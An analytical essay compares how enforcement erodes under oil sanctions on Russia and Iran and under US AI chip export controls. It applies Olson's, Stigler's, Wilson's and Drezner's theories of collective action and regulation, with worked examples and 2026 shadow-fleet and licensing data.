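# Few large gainers or many small ones: how enforcement erodes in oil sanctions and in AI compute controls

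## What are the two kinds of control, and what counts as enforcement erosion?

Oil sanctions are legal limits on buying, shipping, insuring or paying for a target state's oil. Governments use them to cut the income of a state they want to weaken or coerce, as they did with Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in 1990 and now do with Russia and Iran. AI compute controls are limits on access to, or use of, the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence. The main ones in force are American rules intended to keep the best chips out of Chinese hands. Complying with either kind of control means giving up money. A refiner passes over cheap crude, or a chip designer turns away a large customer, and either could profit by ceasing to comply while the control is in force.

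With oil, that profit spreads over many states, traders, shipowners and refiners, each with a small share (diffuse gains). With AI chips, a few very large firms would take most of it (concentrated gains). The economist Mancur Olson argued in the 1960s that small groups with big individual stakes organise more easily than large groups with small ones. If he was right, enforcement should erode differently in each case. Checking this takes care because "enforcement is weakening" can mean several things that don't change together.

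### How an oil sanction works

A government that sanctions another country's oil cannot order that country to stop pumping, and it usually cannot order third countries to stop buying. It can bind its own companies, though, and a cargo of crude needs a buyer, a tanker, an insurer to cover spills, and a bank. A sanction can restrict any or all of these. For Iraq, the United Nations took control of the payments. *IRAQ*, a backgrounder from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a programme, begun in 1996, that let Iraq sell oil to pay for food and other necessities while the proceeds went into UN escrow accounts.

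For Russia, the sanctioning states had the more awkward aim of cutting its earnings while keeping its oil on the world market. So the G7 countries, the European Union and Australia banned their own imports of Russian oil and set a price cap for oil going elsewhere. Their firms may ship or insure that oil only if it sells at or below the cap. The American version of the cap took effect for crude on 5 December 2022. In its guidance, the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC (2022), listed six services that the cap covers: trading, financing, shipping, insurance, flagging (registering a ship with a country) and customs brokering. An American trader could still buy Russian crude at or below the cap and deliver it to a refinery in any country that had not banned it.

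An insurer in London or New York mostly takes its customer's word for what a refinery in Asia paid. OFAC sorted firms by how much access they have to price information. Traders and brokers must keep invoices or contracts. Banks, ship agents and customs brokers must ask for such papers where practicable, and otherwise get a signed attestation that the oil sold within the cap. Insurers, shipowners and flag registries need only the attestation. A firm that keeps these records for five years and acts in good faith faces no penalty if the customer lied. Freight must be listed separately at a reasonable rate, because a buyer could otherwise pay the capped price for the oil and send the seller the rest through an inflated shipping bill. OFAC later tightened this requirement, and according to the law firm Seward & Kissel, traders had until 19 February 2024 to start keeping itemised records of such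 extra costs.

The cap leaves a good deal of trade uncovered. It stops applying after the first sale on land outside Russia, and crude that a third country refines into diesel no longer counts as Russian. More importantly, the cap binds only firms in participating states, so a tanker whose owner, insurer and flag are all outside the coalition can carry Russian oil at any price. This gap allows for the shadow fleet, the tankers with obscure ownership or insurance that carry sanctioned oil.

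### How a chip export control works

Chip export controls start with the product and then consider the customer. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs them using a performance threshold, a licence requirement and a check on the end user. The threshold is based on a chip's "total processing performance", which is roughly its peak number of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An exporter needs a licence to send a chip above the threshold to a listed country, and BIS announces in advance how it will treat applications. It may apply a "presumption of denial", refusing unless the applicant can show why it should approve, or "case-by-case review", in which officials weigh each application on its merits and approval is a real possibility.

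The end-user check deals with what happens after the sale. For chips whose export to China it now reviews case by case, BIS requires that the Chinese purchaser have compliance procedures, including screening of its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States test the product first. The check's effectiveness depends on how willing the seller and buyer are to investigate, so it resembles the oil insurer's attestation.

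For some years the controls depended more on where a chip was than on who used it. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole* explains that a Chinese company that could not legally buy a top Nvidia processor could still rent time on one abroad. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts this renting. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million points of total processing performance to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. That threshold equals about 570 chips scoring just under 21,000 points each, a small cluster by frontier AI standards.

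The American rules of October 2022 and October 2023 also restricted the equipment that Chinese factories would need to make their own chips, as well as the chips themselves, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The United States needs other countries' help to restrict this equipment, since some of the essential machines are made abroad. The Dutch government blocks exports of the most advanced lithography machines, made by the Dutch firm ASML. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* says this should in principle keep China from producing chips of the two- and three-nanometre generations. Japan has its own licence rules for chipmaking equipment. These controls fall short of an embargo, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* listed older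 chip technology, some tools and some advanced chips under licence among the things Chinese buyers could still get.

The enforcers therefore differ as much as the goods do. The UN Security Council imposed the sanctions on Iraq and depended on its members to enforce them. Each member of the price cap coalition polices its own firms, and any joint tightening needs agreement. According to the European Commission's *EU adopts 20th package of sanctions against Russia* (2026), the EU's April 2026 package created the legal basis for a complete ban on maritime services for Russian oil but left the starting date to a later decision, in coordination with the G7. The sanctions on Iranian oil are mainly American. For AI chips, one department in Washington can change the main rule by itself. This difference complicates any test of Olson's idea. If chip rules loosen quickly, the cause might be the influence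 of a few powerful firms, or it might be that only one office has to be persuaded.

### Chip export controls and training limits

A second kind of AI compute control is the training limit, a cap or pause on the computing power used to develop frontier (most capable) AI models. The best-known proposal is probably from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, which asked laboratories in a March 2023 open letter to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The laboratories did not pause. Training limits remain mostly proposals, and they have no enforcement record against which to measure erosion.

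The difference matters because the two controls burden different companies. Under a chip export control, the seller loses a foreign customer, while an American AI developer loses nothing directly and may even gain if a Chinese rival has less computing power. A training limit would restrict the developer's own main business at home. The two controls also measure different things. Export officials can score a chip from its specifications and ask where it is being shipped. Enforcing a training limit would require knowing how much computation a company had used to train a particular model inside its own data centres. The November 2026 rule is a small step towards that because it counts computing power delivered to a customer, but it restricts who gets the computing power and doesn't limit what anyone may train. Evidence from chip export controls therefore applies to training limits only by analogy.

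### Evasion and formal relaxation

Defection means that a state or firm either takes the gain a control forbids or gets the control loosened so that it can take that gain.

Evasion means breaking or sidestepping a rule that remains in force. In Iraq, for example, CFR reports that Saddam Hussein's government collected about $228 million in illegal surcharges, at 25 to 30 cents a barrel, from companies that wanted to buy its oil. The rule that all proceeds go to the UN account never changed, but the buyers and the Iraqi government went around it. Evasion also includes conduct that may be lawful where it happens, such as carrying Russian oil above the cap on a tanker with no Western owner or insurer. Calling this evasion may seem unfair to the shipowner, but the sanctioning states lose the effect they wanted whether or not the conduct is lawful.

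Formal relaxation is defection through the rule itself, by exemption, licence, weaker threshold or repeal. In January 2026, the US government moved Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China and Macau, through BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The new limits are a score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Exporting under such a licence complies with the rule. The relaxation was partial, since applications to re-export the same chips, or to ship them to China from a third country, still face a presumption of denial, according to the law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026).

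Sometimes officials leave a rule on the books and stop applying it. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips. Morrison Foerster report that BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but formally rescinded most of it only eighteen months later, in November 2026. Enforcement erosion therefore has to include any of a lasting rise in evasion, a series of formal relaxations, or a fall in the effort put into detection and punishment. One bad month of smuggling or one narrow licence doesn't qualify.

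### Four measures of erosion

Four measures make the oil and chip cases comparable: the share of forbidden trade that gets through, the number and size of formal relaxations, the effort governments spend on detection and punishment, and the time they need to restore a weakened rule.

Most people think of enforcement erosion as the share of forbidden trade that gets through, which is the hardest measure to observe because successful evaders don't report what they do. For Russian oil there is a decent proxy. Wickenden (2026), in *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*, found that shadow tankers already under sanctions carried 60% of Russia's seaborne oil that month, and tankers with owners or insurers in the G7 and allied countries carried another 37%. These figures don't count violations, since some of the 60% may have sold within the price cap and some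 of the 37% may have travelled on false attestations. The share is harder to measure for chips because the rules on what is forbidden keep changing. A rental contract that drew no objection in October 2026 may need a licence now, and Morrison Foerster call the department's assertions about the legality of some earlier arrangements contestable.

Formal relaxations are public, so anyone can count them, but a count alone misleads because some relax far more than others. OFAC's *General License No. 131J* (2026) is, to judge by its letter, the eleventh version of one exemption for Lukoil, a Russian oil company under US sanctions, and it replaced a version only four weeks old. It lets companies negotiate to buy Lukoil's foreign arm, and keep that arm running in the meantime, but no money may go to Russia and any sale needs a further permit. By contrast, the single H200 rule opened a whole class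 of chips. It can also be hard to tell whether a change loosens or tightens a rule. In July 2026 the EU cited the closure of the Strait of Hormuz when it suspended the automatic adjustment of its price cap until 15 July 2027 (Schuler, 2026, *EU Targets Russian Shadow Fleet, Banks and Crypto*). The suspension most likely kept the rule tighter, though it looks like a relaxation, because the adjustment follows market prices and, with the strait closed, would probably have raised the cap above $44.10 a barrel.

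Enforcement effort shows up in staff, inspections, prosecutions and blacklists. The EU's July package brought the number of ships under its sanctions to 673, according to Schuler, and in November the Council of the EU (*Ukraine*, 2026) listed another 12 people and 101 entities for financing Russia's war or supporting the shadow fleet. Rising numbers like these rule out erosion in which officials lose interest. They don't show that the effort works, because a blacklist may grow through better policing or because there are more ships to list.

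How long it takes to restore a control depends a lot on how officials wrote the relaxation. Some exemptions carry an expiry date. The Moscow Times' *White House Allows Russian Oil Sanctions Waiver to Expire for Third Time* (2026) reports that a US waiver for Russian seaborne crude ran out in June 2026 for the third time. The old prohibition came back without a new rule, though the two earlier expiries had evidently not lasted. A change to the standing licence policy, like the one for the H200, stays until BIS writes another rule. To reverse evasion, governments have to find the ships, shell companies and middlemen one at a time, because there is no text to amend, and meanwhile the evaders keep the contacts and equipment they have built up.

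The price cap and the first big American chip controls both date from the last months of 2022, so we can compare how fast they have eroded without adjusting much for a head start. Which has eroded faster still depends on the measure. The H200 rule counts as a sudden, large relaxation, yet few chips moved. The trade lawyer Thomas Howell, in CSIS's *Export Controls*, notes that Chinese customs officials told agents in January 2026 that the H200 was "not permitted" to enter, and that Nvidia reportedly expected no meaningful shipments in the near term. Measured by the share of chips getting through, the relaxation had hardly begun to matter. Russian oil shows the opposite pattern, with European governments adding to their blacklists while ships already on such lists carry most of the cargo. Slow erosion can also be very hard to reverse, whereas the next rule can undo a sudden relaxation.

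## What does collective-action theory predict?

A company that evades a control keeps the profit and bears the risk itself. If it gets the rule formally relaxed instead, every other company under the rule can sell too, including those that spent nothing on lobbying. Each company that stands to gain would therefore rather have someone else pay for the lobbying, a problem that doesn't arise with evasion. Collective-action theory is an attempt to predict when anyone will pay despite this incentive.

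### Why large groups rarely lobby

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that people in a large group usually won't act together to further a shared interest, even if they are all rational, self-interested and agreed on the goal. This is because they are seeking what he called a collective good, a benefit that a group cannot withhold from any of its members once it exists. Olson's dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) gives the example of farmers who would all gain from a tariff on the crop they grow. Each farmer gets only a tiny part of what his dues to the campaign buy, and he gets the tariff without paying if the others succeed. He therefore does better by free riding, but if all the farmers do so, there is no tariff.

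The 1965 book puts this as an inequality. Suppose some property owners want a tax rebate. Let V be the total gain to the group, F the fraction of it that goes to one owner, and C the cost of winning the rebate. That owner gains from paying for the whole campaign if F × V is greater than C. This may be true for the owner of a vast estate but almost certainly not for the owner of a cottage.

Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would profit from the collective good even after paying for all of it. That member will probably provide it, without any organisation. In an "intermediate" group no member would profit from buying the good alone, but there are few enough members to notice who is contributing. They may or may not strike a bargain, and Olson thought theory couldn't say which. A "latent" group has so many members that nobody notices whether any one of them contributes.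 It won't provide the good unless someone coerces the members or offers a "selective incentive", a reward or punishment that depends on whether the member contributed. Olson's example was the American Medical Association, which doctors joined partly for its journals and other services, with its political power as a by-product.

The number of members doesn't by itself determine whether a group is privileged, because stakes are often unequal. A group of a hundred in which one member takes half the gain can be privileged, while a group of twenty equals may not be. Inequality also affects who provides the good. The member with the largest share provides as much as suits it, and the others, who receive that amount too, then have no reason to add more. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The group still ends up with less than it would collectively want, because the member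 providing the good counts only its own share of the benefit.

Olson used the argument to explain why business lobbies so effectively in a democracy where business owners are a small minority. Most industries contain few firms. Of 421 trade associations in the American metal products industry, 153 had fewer than twenty members. A very large firm with a political interest unique to itself is a "group of one", so it has no collective-action problem and can hire lobbyists as it would hire accountants.

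He also described a limit on this power that people tend to forget. Business as a whole is a large latent group. About 5% of the members of the National Association of Manufacturers supplied half its money, and the association still failed to stop measures it opposed. A small group does well on a narrow question where nobody else has organised, and less well on a question that divides the country. Chip export controls could be either kind of question. A chip company would presumably rather argue about the memory bandwidth at which a chip needs a licence, which is a very narrow question, than about whether to supply a rival power with better computers, which is a broad one.

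### Who gets the rules changed?

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler asked what industries want from the state and how they get it. A political party needs votes and resources, and an industry seeking a favourable rule must supply them. Voters who each lose a few dollars from the rule have little reason to find out about it. A politician who refuses favours to ten large industries gives all ten a reason to fund an opponent, and cannot win office on the support of people who mildly dislike one subsidy or another. Stigler concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit.

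That sentence has drawn much criticism. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket calls it Stigler's clearest case of overclaiming. In a chapter on Stigler's article, Carrigan and Coglianese point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there, although readers now identify the article with that idea. The strong version of his claim doesn't fit export controls, since no chip designer asked Washington to forbid its own sales. Stigler did allow for burdensome rules as exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey. His argument is more useful here for explaining how firms reshape a rule that somebody else imposed.

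Stigler's evidence for an advantage from concentration was also weaker than the article's fame suggests. He looked at when American states first licensed eleven occupations, from barbers to physicians. He expected earlier licensing where the occupation was larger and where more of its members lived in big cities and could organise easily. Fewer than half of the results were statistically significant, though all nine that were significant were in the direction he expected. The two factors explained between 1% and 33% of the variation, depending on the occupation. Stigler said that the results were not robust and suspected that the data were too crude.

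The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought the capture theory misguided. He sent students into government agencies to test it, according to Contemporary Thinkers' page on *The Politics of Regulation*, the book he edited in 1980. Wilson's alternative, as Gustavsson (1980) describes it in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, classifies policy changes by whether they disperse or concentrate their costs and their benefits. The textbook chapter *The Study of American Government* (2017) gives examples of all four combinations.

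Majoritarian politics arises when nearly everybody gains and nearly everybody pays, as with Social Security. Leaders appeal to large blocs of voters, and interest groups matter less. Interest group politics arises when one small group gains and another loses. Organised groups then fight over the policy, as they did when Congress made companies give 60 days' notice of plant closures. Client politics arises when a small group gains and the cost is spread thinly, as with farm price supports, which most shoppers never notice. Entrepreneurial politics arises when a small group pays for a benefit to the public, as with car safety rules. These rules tend to need a "policy entrepreneur", somebody like the consumer advocate Ralph Nader who assembles a majority for people who haven't organised themselves.

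Imposing a chip export control is entrepreneurial politics, since a few sellers lose revenue so that the whole country may be safer. Relaxing it is client politics, because those sellers gain and everybody bears any loss of security. So we should expect the control to be hard to impose and fairly easy to loosen. An oil sanction is closer to majoritarian politics, at least inside the sanctioning countries, where traders, insurers and motorists share the cost.

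These categories describe perceptions, which can change. *The Study of American Government* notes that voters may ignore benefits for oil companies when petrol costs a dollar a gallon but object to them when it costs three. Tobacco growers lost support once the public worried about smoking. After the Love Canal spill near Buffalo in the late 1970s, oil and chemical companies that had enjoyed tax breaks had to pay special taxes for toxic waste clean-up. A chip seller might lose its favoured position just as quickly after a public scandal over how a foreign army used American chips.

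### Why wider cooperation hasn't made sanctions work better

The governments that impose a sanction have a collective-action problem of their own. All of them benefit if the target gives in, but each loses some trade, and each would do best by trading while the others held firm. They have reason to recruit as many states as possible, since a target with fewer alternative customers should suffer more.

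Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, found that the record doesn't support this. Repeated statistical tests had shown either no significant link or a negative one between cooperation among sanctioning states and the success of sanctions. He considered three explanations. States might seek allies mainly in the hardest disputes, where sanctions would fail anyway. A coalition might unite around a principle, such as the integrity of borders, and then be unable to compromise with the target. Or the coalition might agree on sanctions and then fail to enforce them.

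Drezner tested these explanations on sanctions from 1914 to 1990, with 110 episodes in the main test, and found little support for either bargaining explanation but much more for enforcement. Without the backing of an international organisation, more cooperation among the sanctioning countries went with significantly smaller concessions from the target. With that backing the effect was positive, although it narrowly missed statistical significance when he measured success by how fully the target met the demand rather than by the size of its concessions. He argues that a target facing a loose coalition will wait for it to fall apart. An organisation such as the UN can reassure wavering members that the others are holding firm, compensate those that lose most, and give governments an answer to domestic lobbies.

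Drezner separated two kinds of enforcement failure, which correspond roughly to evasion and formal relaxation. "Sanctions busting" is illicit trade by private firms. During the UN sanctions on Yugoslavia in the 1990s, more than a thousand loaded trucks a week passed between Macedonia and Serbia, according to one report. "Backsliding" is a government's open change of policy. In January 1980 the main grain exporters pledged not to exploit the American grain embargo on the Soviet Union. Within days the Soviets offered Argentina 25% above the market price, and Argentina withdrew from the pledge. Australia and Canada then increased their own sales, the Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes that year, and President Reagan lifted the embargo three months after taking office.

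Drezner concluded that backsliding was what weakened the sanctions. The target's costs rose from about 1% of national income with no cooperation to about 3.6% with significant cooperation, and in a regression they rose whether or not an organisation was involved. If smuggling had been the main problem, adding countries to a coalition without an organisation behind it should not have raised those costs. This is decent evidence, but only ten of the 110 episodes involved significant cooperation. Drezner also measured what targets conceded, but a sanction can leak badly without affecting concessions, or be well enforced and still win none. His data end in 1990, long before the price cap.

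Olson's categories suggest why a lone enforcer might do better than a loose coalition. If one state gains enough from a sanction that it would enforce it alone, the enforcers are what Olson calls a privileged group. The United States is close to that position with AI chips, though not with the machines that make them. The oil price cap coalition looks more like an intermediate group, in which each government watches what the others do.

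### Two conditions

The choices facing a firm under either kind of control can be reduced to two inequalities. The lobbying condition extends Olson's by allowing for the fact that money spent on lobbying buys only a better chance of success. A firm lobbies for a relaxation if

share of the total gain × total gain × added chance of success > cost of lobbying.

The evasion condition has no term for anybody else's gain. An actor evades if

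its own gain > chance of detection × penalty.

As an invented example, suppose that relaxing a control would be worth $10 billion in total to everyone it binds, and that $10 million of lobbying raises the chance of relaxation by one percentage point. One percent of $10 billion is $100 million, so a firm can expect to get back more than the $10 million it spends only if its share of the gain is over 10%. At most nine firms could have a share that large.

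The $10 billion could be split among a thousand traders or go to a single firm. In the first case, each trader would gain $10 million, and a trader who evades has a 5% chance of a $50 million penalty. In the second, the firm would gain the whole amount, and if it evades it has a 60% chance of losing $35 billion in fines, lost licences and lost business.

| | One of a thousand traders | One firm with the whole gain |
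|---|---|---|
| Gain from defection | $10 million | $10 billion |
| Expected gain from $10 million of lobbying | $100,000 | $100 million |
| Expected penalty for evasion | $2.5 million | $21 billion |
| Best choice | Evade, don't lobby | Comply, and lobby |

The traders could in principle split the cost. If all thousand contributed $10,000, they would raise the $10 million, and each would have an expected gain of $100,000. But a single trader's $10,000 adds only a thousandth of a percentage point to the chance of success, which is worth $100,000 to the traders as a group and $100 to the trader who paid. Each trader does better by keeping the money, although all of them would be better off if they all contributed.

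The single firm complies while the traders evade entirely because the firm is more likely to be caught. The firm's penalty is three and a half times its gain, which is less harsh than the trader's penalty of five times the gain. If the firm also faced only a 5% chance of detection, its expected penalty would be $1.75 billion and it would evade. Olson's theory explains why the traders don't lobby, but predicting that a large gainer won't evade also requires assuming that large gainers are easier to catch.

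That assumption is reasonable in general. A firm that sells $10 billion of forbidden goods has to move them, book the revenue and keep thousands of employees quiet. Investigators also have limited time. If they can complete fifty investigations a year, they can look into 5% of a thousand traders, or spend the whole year on one company. Drezner likewise describes the cost of policing thousands of private agents as extremely high. Still, the assumption could fail for a particular product, so the rate at which officials detect smuggled chips matters a great deal.

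The chance of success that lobbying adds depends on how many offices have to agree. Suppose two governments must both approve a relaxation, each independently has a 50% chance of doing so, and $10 million of lobbying raises that chance by one percentage point in one of them. The chance that both approve then rises by only half a point, so a gainer needs 20% of the total gain, rather than 10%, to break even on lobbying. Lobbying would therefore be a better investment against the main chip rule, which one department can change, than against the price cap, even if the two groups of gainers were identical.

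### Few gainers lobby and many evade

Together, the two conditions predict that enforcement should erode mainly by formal relaxation where a few firms would take most of the gain, and mainly by evasion where the gain is spread over many. Evasion fits Olson's remark that people usually pursue purely individual interests most efficiently by acting on their own. A trader who buys a cargo of sanctioned crude needs a ship and a bank, but doesn't need the agreement of the other 999 traders.

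The predicted patterns should look different to outsiders. Relaxation requires a decision by officials, so it should come in steps and follow pressure from firms that outsiders can name. Nvidia's lobbying over its sales to China is an obvious case to check. Evasion requires no official decision and should grow through many private choices, each of which may affect the next.

Suppose that investigators catch fifty of the invented traders a year, however many evade. With a hundred evaders, each has a 50% chance of a $50 million penalty, so the expected penalty is $25 million, well above the $10 million gain. With 250, the chance falls to 20% and the expected penalty equals the gain. Beyond that number evasion pays, and every trader who joins makes it safer for the rest. The same enforcement effort can therefore sustain either near-universal compliance or near-universal evasion. Restoring compliance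 once evasion had spread would take more than 200 catches a year, four times as many as were enough when evaders were few. This may be part of why diffuse evasion is so hard to undo. Real investigators would probably get more staff as evasion spread, which would soften the effect.

The two routes can also strengthen or weaken each other, and theory gives conflicting answers about which to expect. Drezner argues that illicit trade builds pressure to legalise it, because a government that can't stop smuggling loses control of part of its economy. But a successful smuggler may want the ban to stay. Stigler observed that industries value rules that keep out new competitors, and a sanction keeps out every trader too cautious to break it. Those who do break it can buy at a discount that would vanish if the trade became legal. On this view, large-scale evasion reduces demand for relaxing the sanction,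 since the people who most wanted the oil already have it.

### Where the prediction could fail

A control might last longer when only a few companies stand to gain from weakening it. Officials can watch five companies far more closely than five thousand, and can also negotiate with them. They can offer compensation, warn of tighter rules, or agree on limits that both sides accept. But such a deal often partially relaxes the control, which is the predicted route to erosion. Small numbers also give each company more leverage. Olson noted that when a group needs every member to take part, any one of them can hold out for most of the gain. If three companies make a product that a rival state needs, all three know that the control fails as soon as one of them sells.

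A more damaging possibility is that a government won't punish a firm it depends on. The evasion condition treats the penalty as certain once officials detect the offence. Suppose instead that the government imposes the $35 billion penalty only 40% of the time after catching the single firm, because the firm supplies its armed forces or makes up so much of the stock market. The expected penalty falls from $21 billion to $8.4 billion, which is less than the $10 billion gain, so the firm evades. It does so whenever the chance of being penalized once caught is below about 48%. Drezner describes the same weakness among states, since a coalition that threatens to punish defectors may no longer want to after the defection. If large firms are too important to punish, they should evade as well as lobby. Large-scale smuggling by a leading chip company would therefore count heavily against the prediction.

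I expect such a case to be rare, though, because a firm with that much influence could get the same gain more safely by applying for a licence, an option the model leaves out. Officials who would hesitate to punish the firm would probably also be willing to hear its case.

Rival firms may also lobby on the other side. Suppose that relaxation would cost a competitor $3 billion, and that spending $10 million on lobbying lowers the chance of relaxation by one percentage point. The competitor's expected loss falls by $30 million, so the lobbying is worth its cost, and the two campaigns may cancel out. In Wilson's terms, client politics has become interest group politics. Stigler found a similar contest over the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits, and farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000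 pounds of cargo if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the country, limits were higher where farms had more trucks and where rail journeys were longer, which made trucks less of a threat to the railways. These factors and road quality explained about half the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks, a better result than Stigler got for occupations.

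Some large firms may even like a costly rule. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) reports economist Sam Peltzman's point that established drug companies can bear the expense of American approval rules much more easily than small innovators can. The lobbying condition predicts pressure to relax a control only from the firms that would gain by it, so counting the large firms affected isn't enough. The outcome depends on what the other large firms would lose if the control were relaxed.

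For oil, the most serious objection is that many small gainers can act through their states. Suppose that 200 of the thousand invented traders live in one country. Together they would take $2 billion, or 20% of the gain, so a government that cares about their profits passes the 10% test that each of them fails alone. The government doesn't have to wait for them to organise. Stigler suggested that in an industry with very many members, such as farming, a political party will take the lead in providing favourable laws to win votes. Small firms may also have more influence in politics than in the market. When the United States rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, and the largest got 3.8%.

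If such a government belongs to the sanctioning coalition, it can press for an exemption or withdraw, as Argentina did over grain. The result is formal relaxation, even though the gains are diffuse. If it is outside the coalition, it can let its traders buy. That counts as evasion, but the chance of a penalty may fall close to zero when a government protects the evaders. Drezner's results suggest that governments have historically done more damage to sanctions than smugglers have. The prediction for oil therefore has to allow for a few large states behind the many small traders. If some of those states are members of the coalition and others are not, a sanction could erode through formal relaxation and evasion at the same time.

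## Has enforcement of the oil sanctions on Russia and Iran eroded as the theory predicts?

The prediction holds only in part. Companies have evaded the sanctions on Russia on a large scale, as one would expect when the gains are diffuse, and a separate tanker fleet has grown up to serve them. But in 2026 the United States also relaxed its own sanctions on Russian oil several times. Theory led us to expect this mainly where a few firms take the gain. The United States did so during an oil shortage, and the officials responsible cited supply and the national interest, not any company's business.

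### How a cargo escapes the price cap

If a tanker loading 700,000 barrels of crude at a Russian port on the Baltic has a Greek owner or a London insurer, the seller has to accept $44.10 a barrel or less, find a buyer who will sign a false attestation, or use a different ship. If refiners in Asia would pay $80, using a ship with no Western owner or insurer would bring the seller an extra $35.90 a barrel, or about $25 million on the cargo, minus the cost of an older ship and worse insurance. At a market price of $50, the same switch would bring in only about $4 million before those costs. Higher oil prices therefore make evasion more profitable even if no government weakens its enforcement.

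The level of the cap has a similar effect. It started at $60 a barrel, and the EU agreed to lower it in July 2025, according to Particle.news' *UK Sanctions 135 Shadow Fleet Tankers as EU Endorses 18th Sanctions Package*. The EU's automatic adjustment, now suspended, would reset the cap at 15% below the recent average price of Russian crude. With oil at $80, the cap would be $68, and switching ships would gain the seller $8.4 million, compared with $25 million under the frozen cap. The frozen cap would cost Russia more if everyone obeyed it, but in this example it also gives the seller about three times as much to gain by evading it.

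Oil sellers could switch only if other ships were available. Russia got many of these ships by buying old tankers. In *The race to sanction Russia's growing shadow fleet*, Brooks and Harris (2025) found that over 40% of the ships new to the shadow fleet had come from EU sellers, especially Greek ones. The share of the Baltic oil trade carried by shadow tankers and other non-Western ships has risen from 25% to 70%, according to Brookings' *An update on Europe's Russia sanctions* (2026).

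### Who takes the gain?

Russia used 285 tankers to export oil in October 2026, and 184 of them belonged to the shadow fleet, according to *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026), a monthly count by the Kyiv School of Economics (KSE) Institute. In the table, the figures for purchases and for G7-linked tankers come from Wickenden, and the others come from KSE.

| Who gains | How | Size in October 2026 |
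|---|---|---|
| Chinese buyers | Discounted fuel | EUR 10.7 billion of purchases (all fossil fuels) |
| Indian buyers | Discounted fuel, some of it refined and resold | EUR 6.4 billion of purchases (all fossil fuels) |
| Ship managers | Management fees | Chinese firms handled 39% of shadow-fleet exports, Russian firms 26% |
| Flag registries | Registration fees | Russia 44% of shadow-fleet shipments, Sierra Leone 19%, Equatorial Guinea 11% |
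| Russian insurers | Premiums | 78 of the 184 shadow tankers |
| G7-linked shipowners and insurers | Freight and premiums | 37% of all seaborne oil |

A refiner gains only the discount from what it would have paid elsewhere, so the gains are much smaller than the purchases. But the shadow fleet carried 3.6 million barrels a day, and at that volume each dollar off the price of a barrel would save buyers about $1.3 billion a year. Some of the benefit comes back to the sanctioning countries. By Wickenden's estimate, they bought EUR 1.6 billion of oil products in October from refineries in India, Turkey and Brunei that use Russian crude. Twelve shipments from these refineries reached EU ports despite an EU ban on products made from Russian crude.

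These gains look more diffuse if one counts firms rather than states. China and India together bought about 73% of Russia's fossil fuel exports by value. Within each country, the trade is split among refiners and traders, but between August and October the state-controlled Indian Oil Corporation bought more shadow-fleet crude than any other buyer KSE Institute could identify. KSE could not trace the destination of 47% of the fleet's shipments. India is an example of a government supporting many smaller gainers. It never joined the price cap coalition, so it can let its refiners buy without asking anyone to change a rule.

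The service providers are smaller and easier to replace. Since December 2025, 41 tankers have carried Russian oil under the flag of Equatorial Guinea. Twenty of them had switched from Cameroon or Sierra Leone, and twelve have already moved on, mostly to the Russian flag. Forty of the 41 were under sanctions from at least one government. A registry's fees are presumably tiny compared with the value of the cargoes it makes possible. Particle.news reports that Britain accused the company Intershipping Services of registering ships under Gabon's flag to carry up to $10 billion of goods a year for Russia.

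Wickenden counted 40 shadow vessels under false flags at the end of October 2026, down from 112 a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of the shadow fleet's deliveries carried by Russian-flagged tankers rose from 6% to 47%. Wired-Gov's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying 'Round the Russian Flag?* (2026) links this shift to the pressure on these foreign registries. Under the law of the sea, a navy may board a ship that falsely claims a nationality, but boarding a Russian ship risks a confrontation with Russia. Enforcement against many small gainers has therefore pushed some of their business towards one large gainer, the Russian state, which has enough at stake to flag and insure the ships itself.

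### How much of the revenue comes from higher prices?

Russia earned EUR 754 million a day from fossil fuel exports in October 2026, by Wickenden's estimate for the research centre CREA, the most since December 2022, when the price cap began. Revenue rose 14% from September while export volumes barely changed, so the month's increase came from prices. In July, revenue had fallen 12% to EUR 683 million a day, also with flat volumes, according to CREA's *July 2026 monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (2026). The Iran war was moving the oil price up and down, and enforcement is unlikely to have recovered and then collapsed again within four months, so October's high revenue is weak evidence that enforcement has eroded.

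The implied price increases for crude and refined products were similar. Crude revenue rose 19% in October on 6% more volume, which implies that the average price rose about 12%. Refined product revenue rose 4% although volume fell 8%, which implies a price rise of about 13%.

KSE found that seaborne oil exports were 6.2% lower than in October 2025, but sanctions may explain little of the drop. Tuapse, Russia's fourth-largest port for oil products before the war, has faced drone attacks since May and has loaded no products since August.

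The shadow fleet's share of exports is a better guide to enforcement than revenue is. Total exports fell over the year while the shadow fleet's rose 8.1%, which implies that its share grew from about 58% to 67%. More of the trade is therefore outside the price cap's reach. High prices may have caused much of this shift by widening the gap between the cap and the market price, so this measure doesn't cleanly separate the effect of prices from that of enforcement either.

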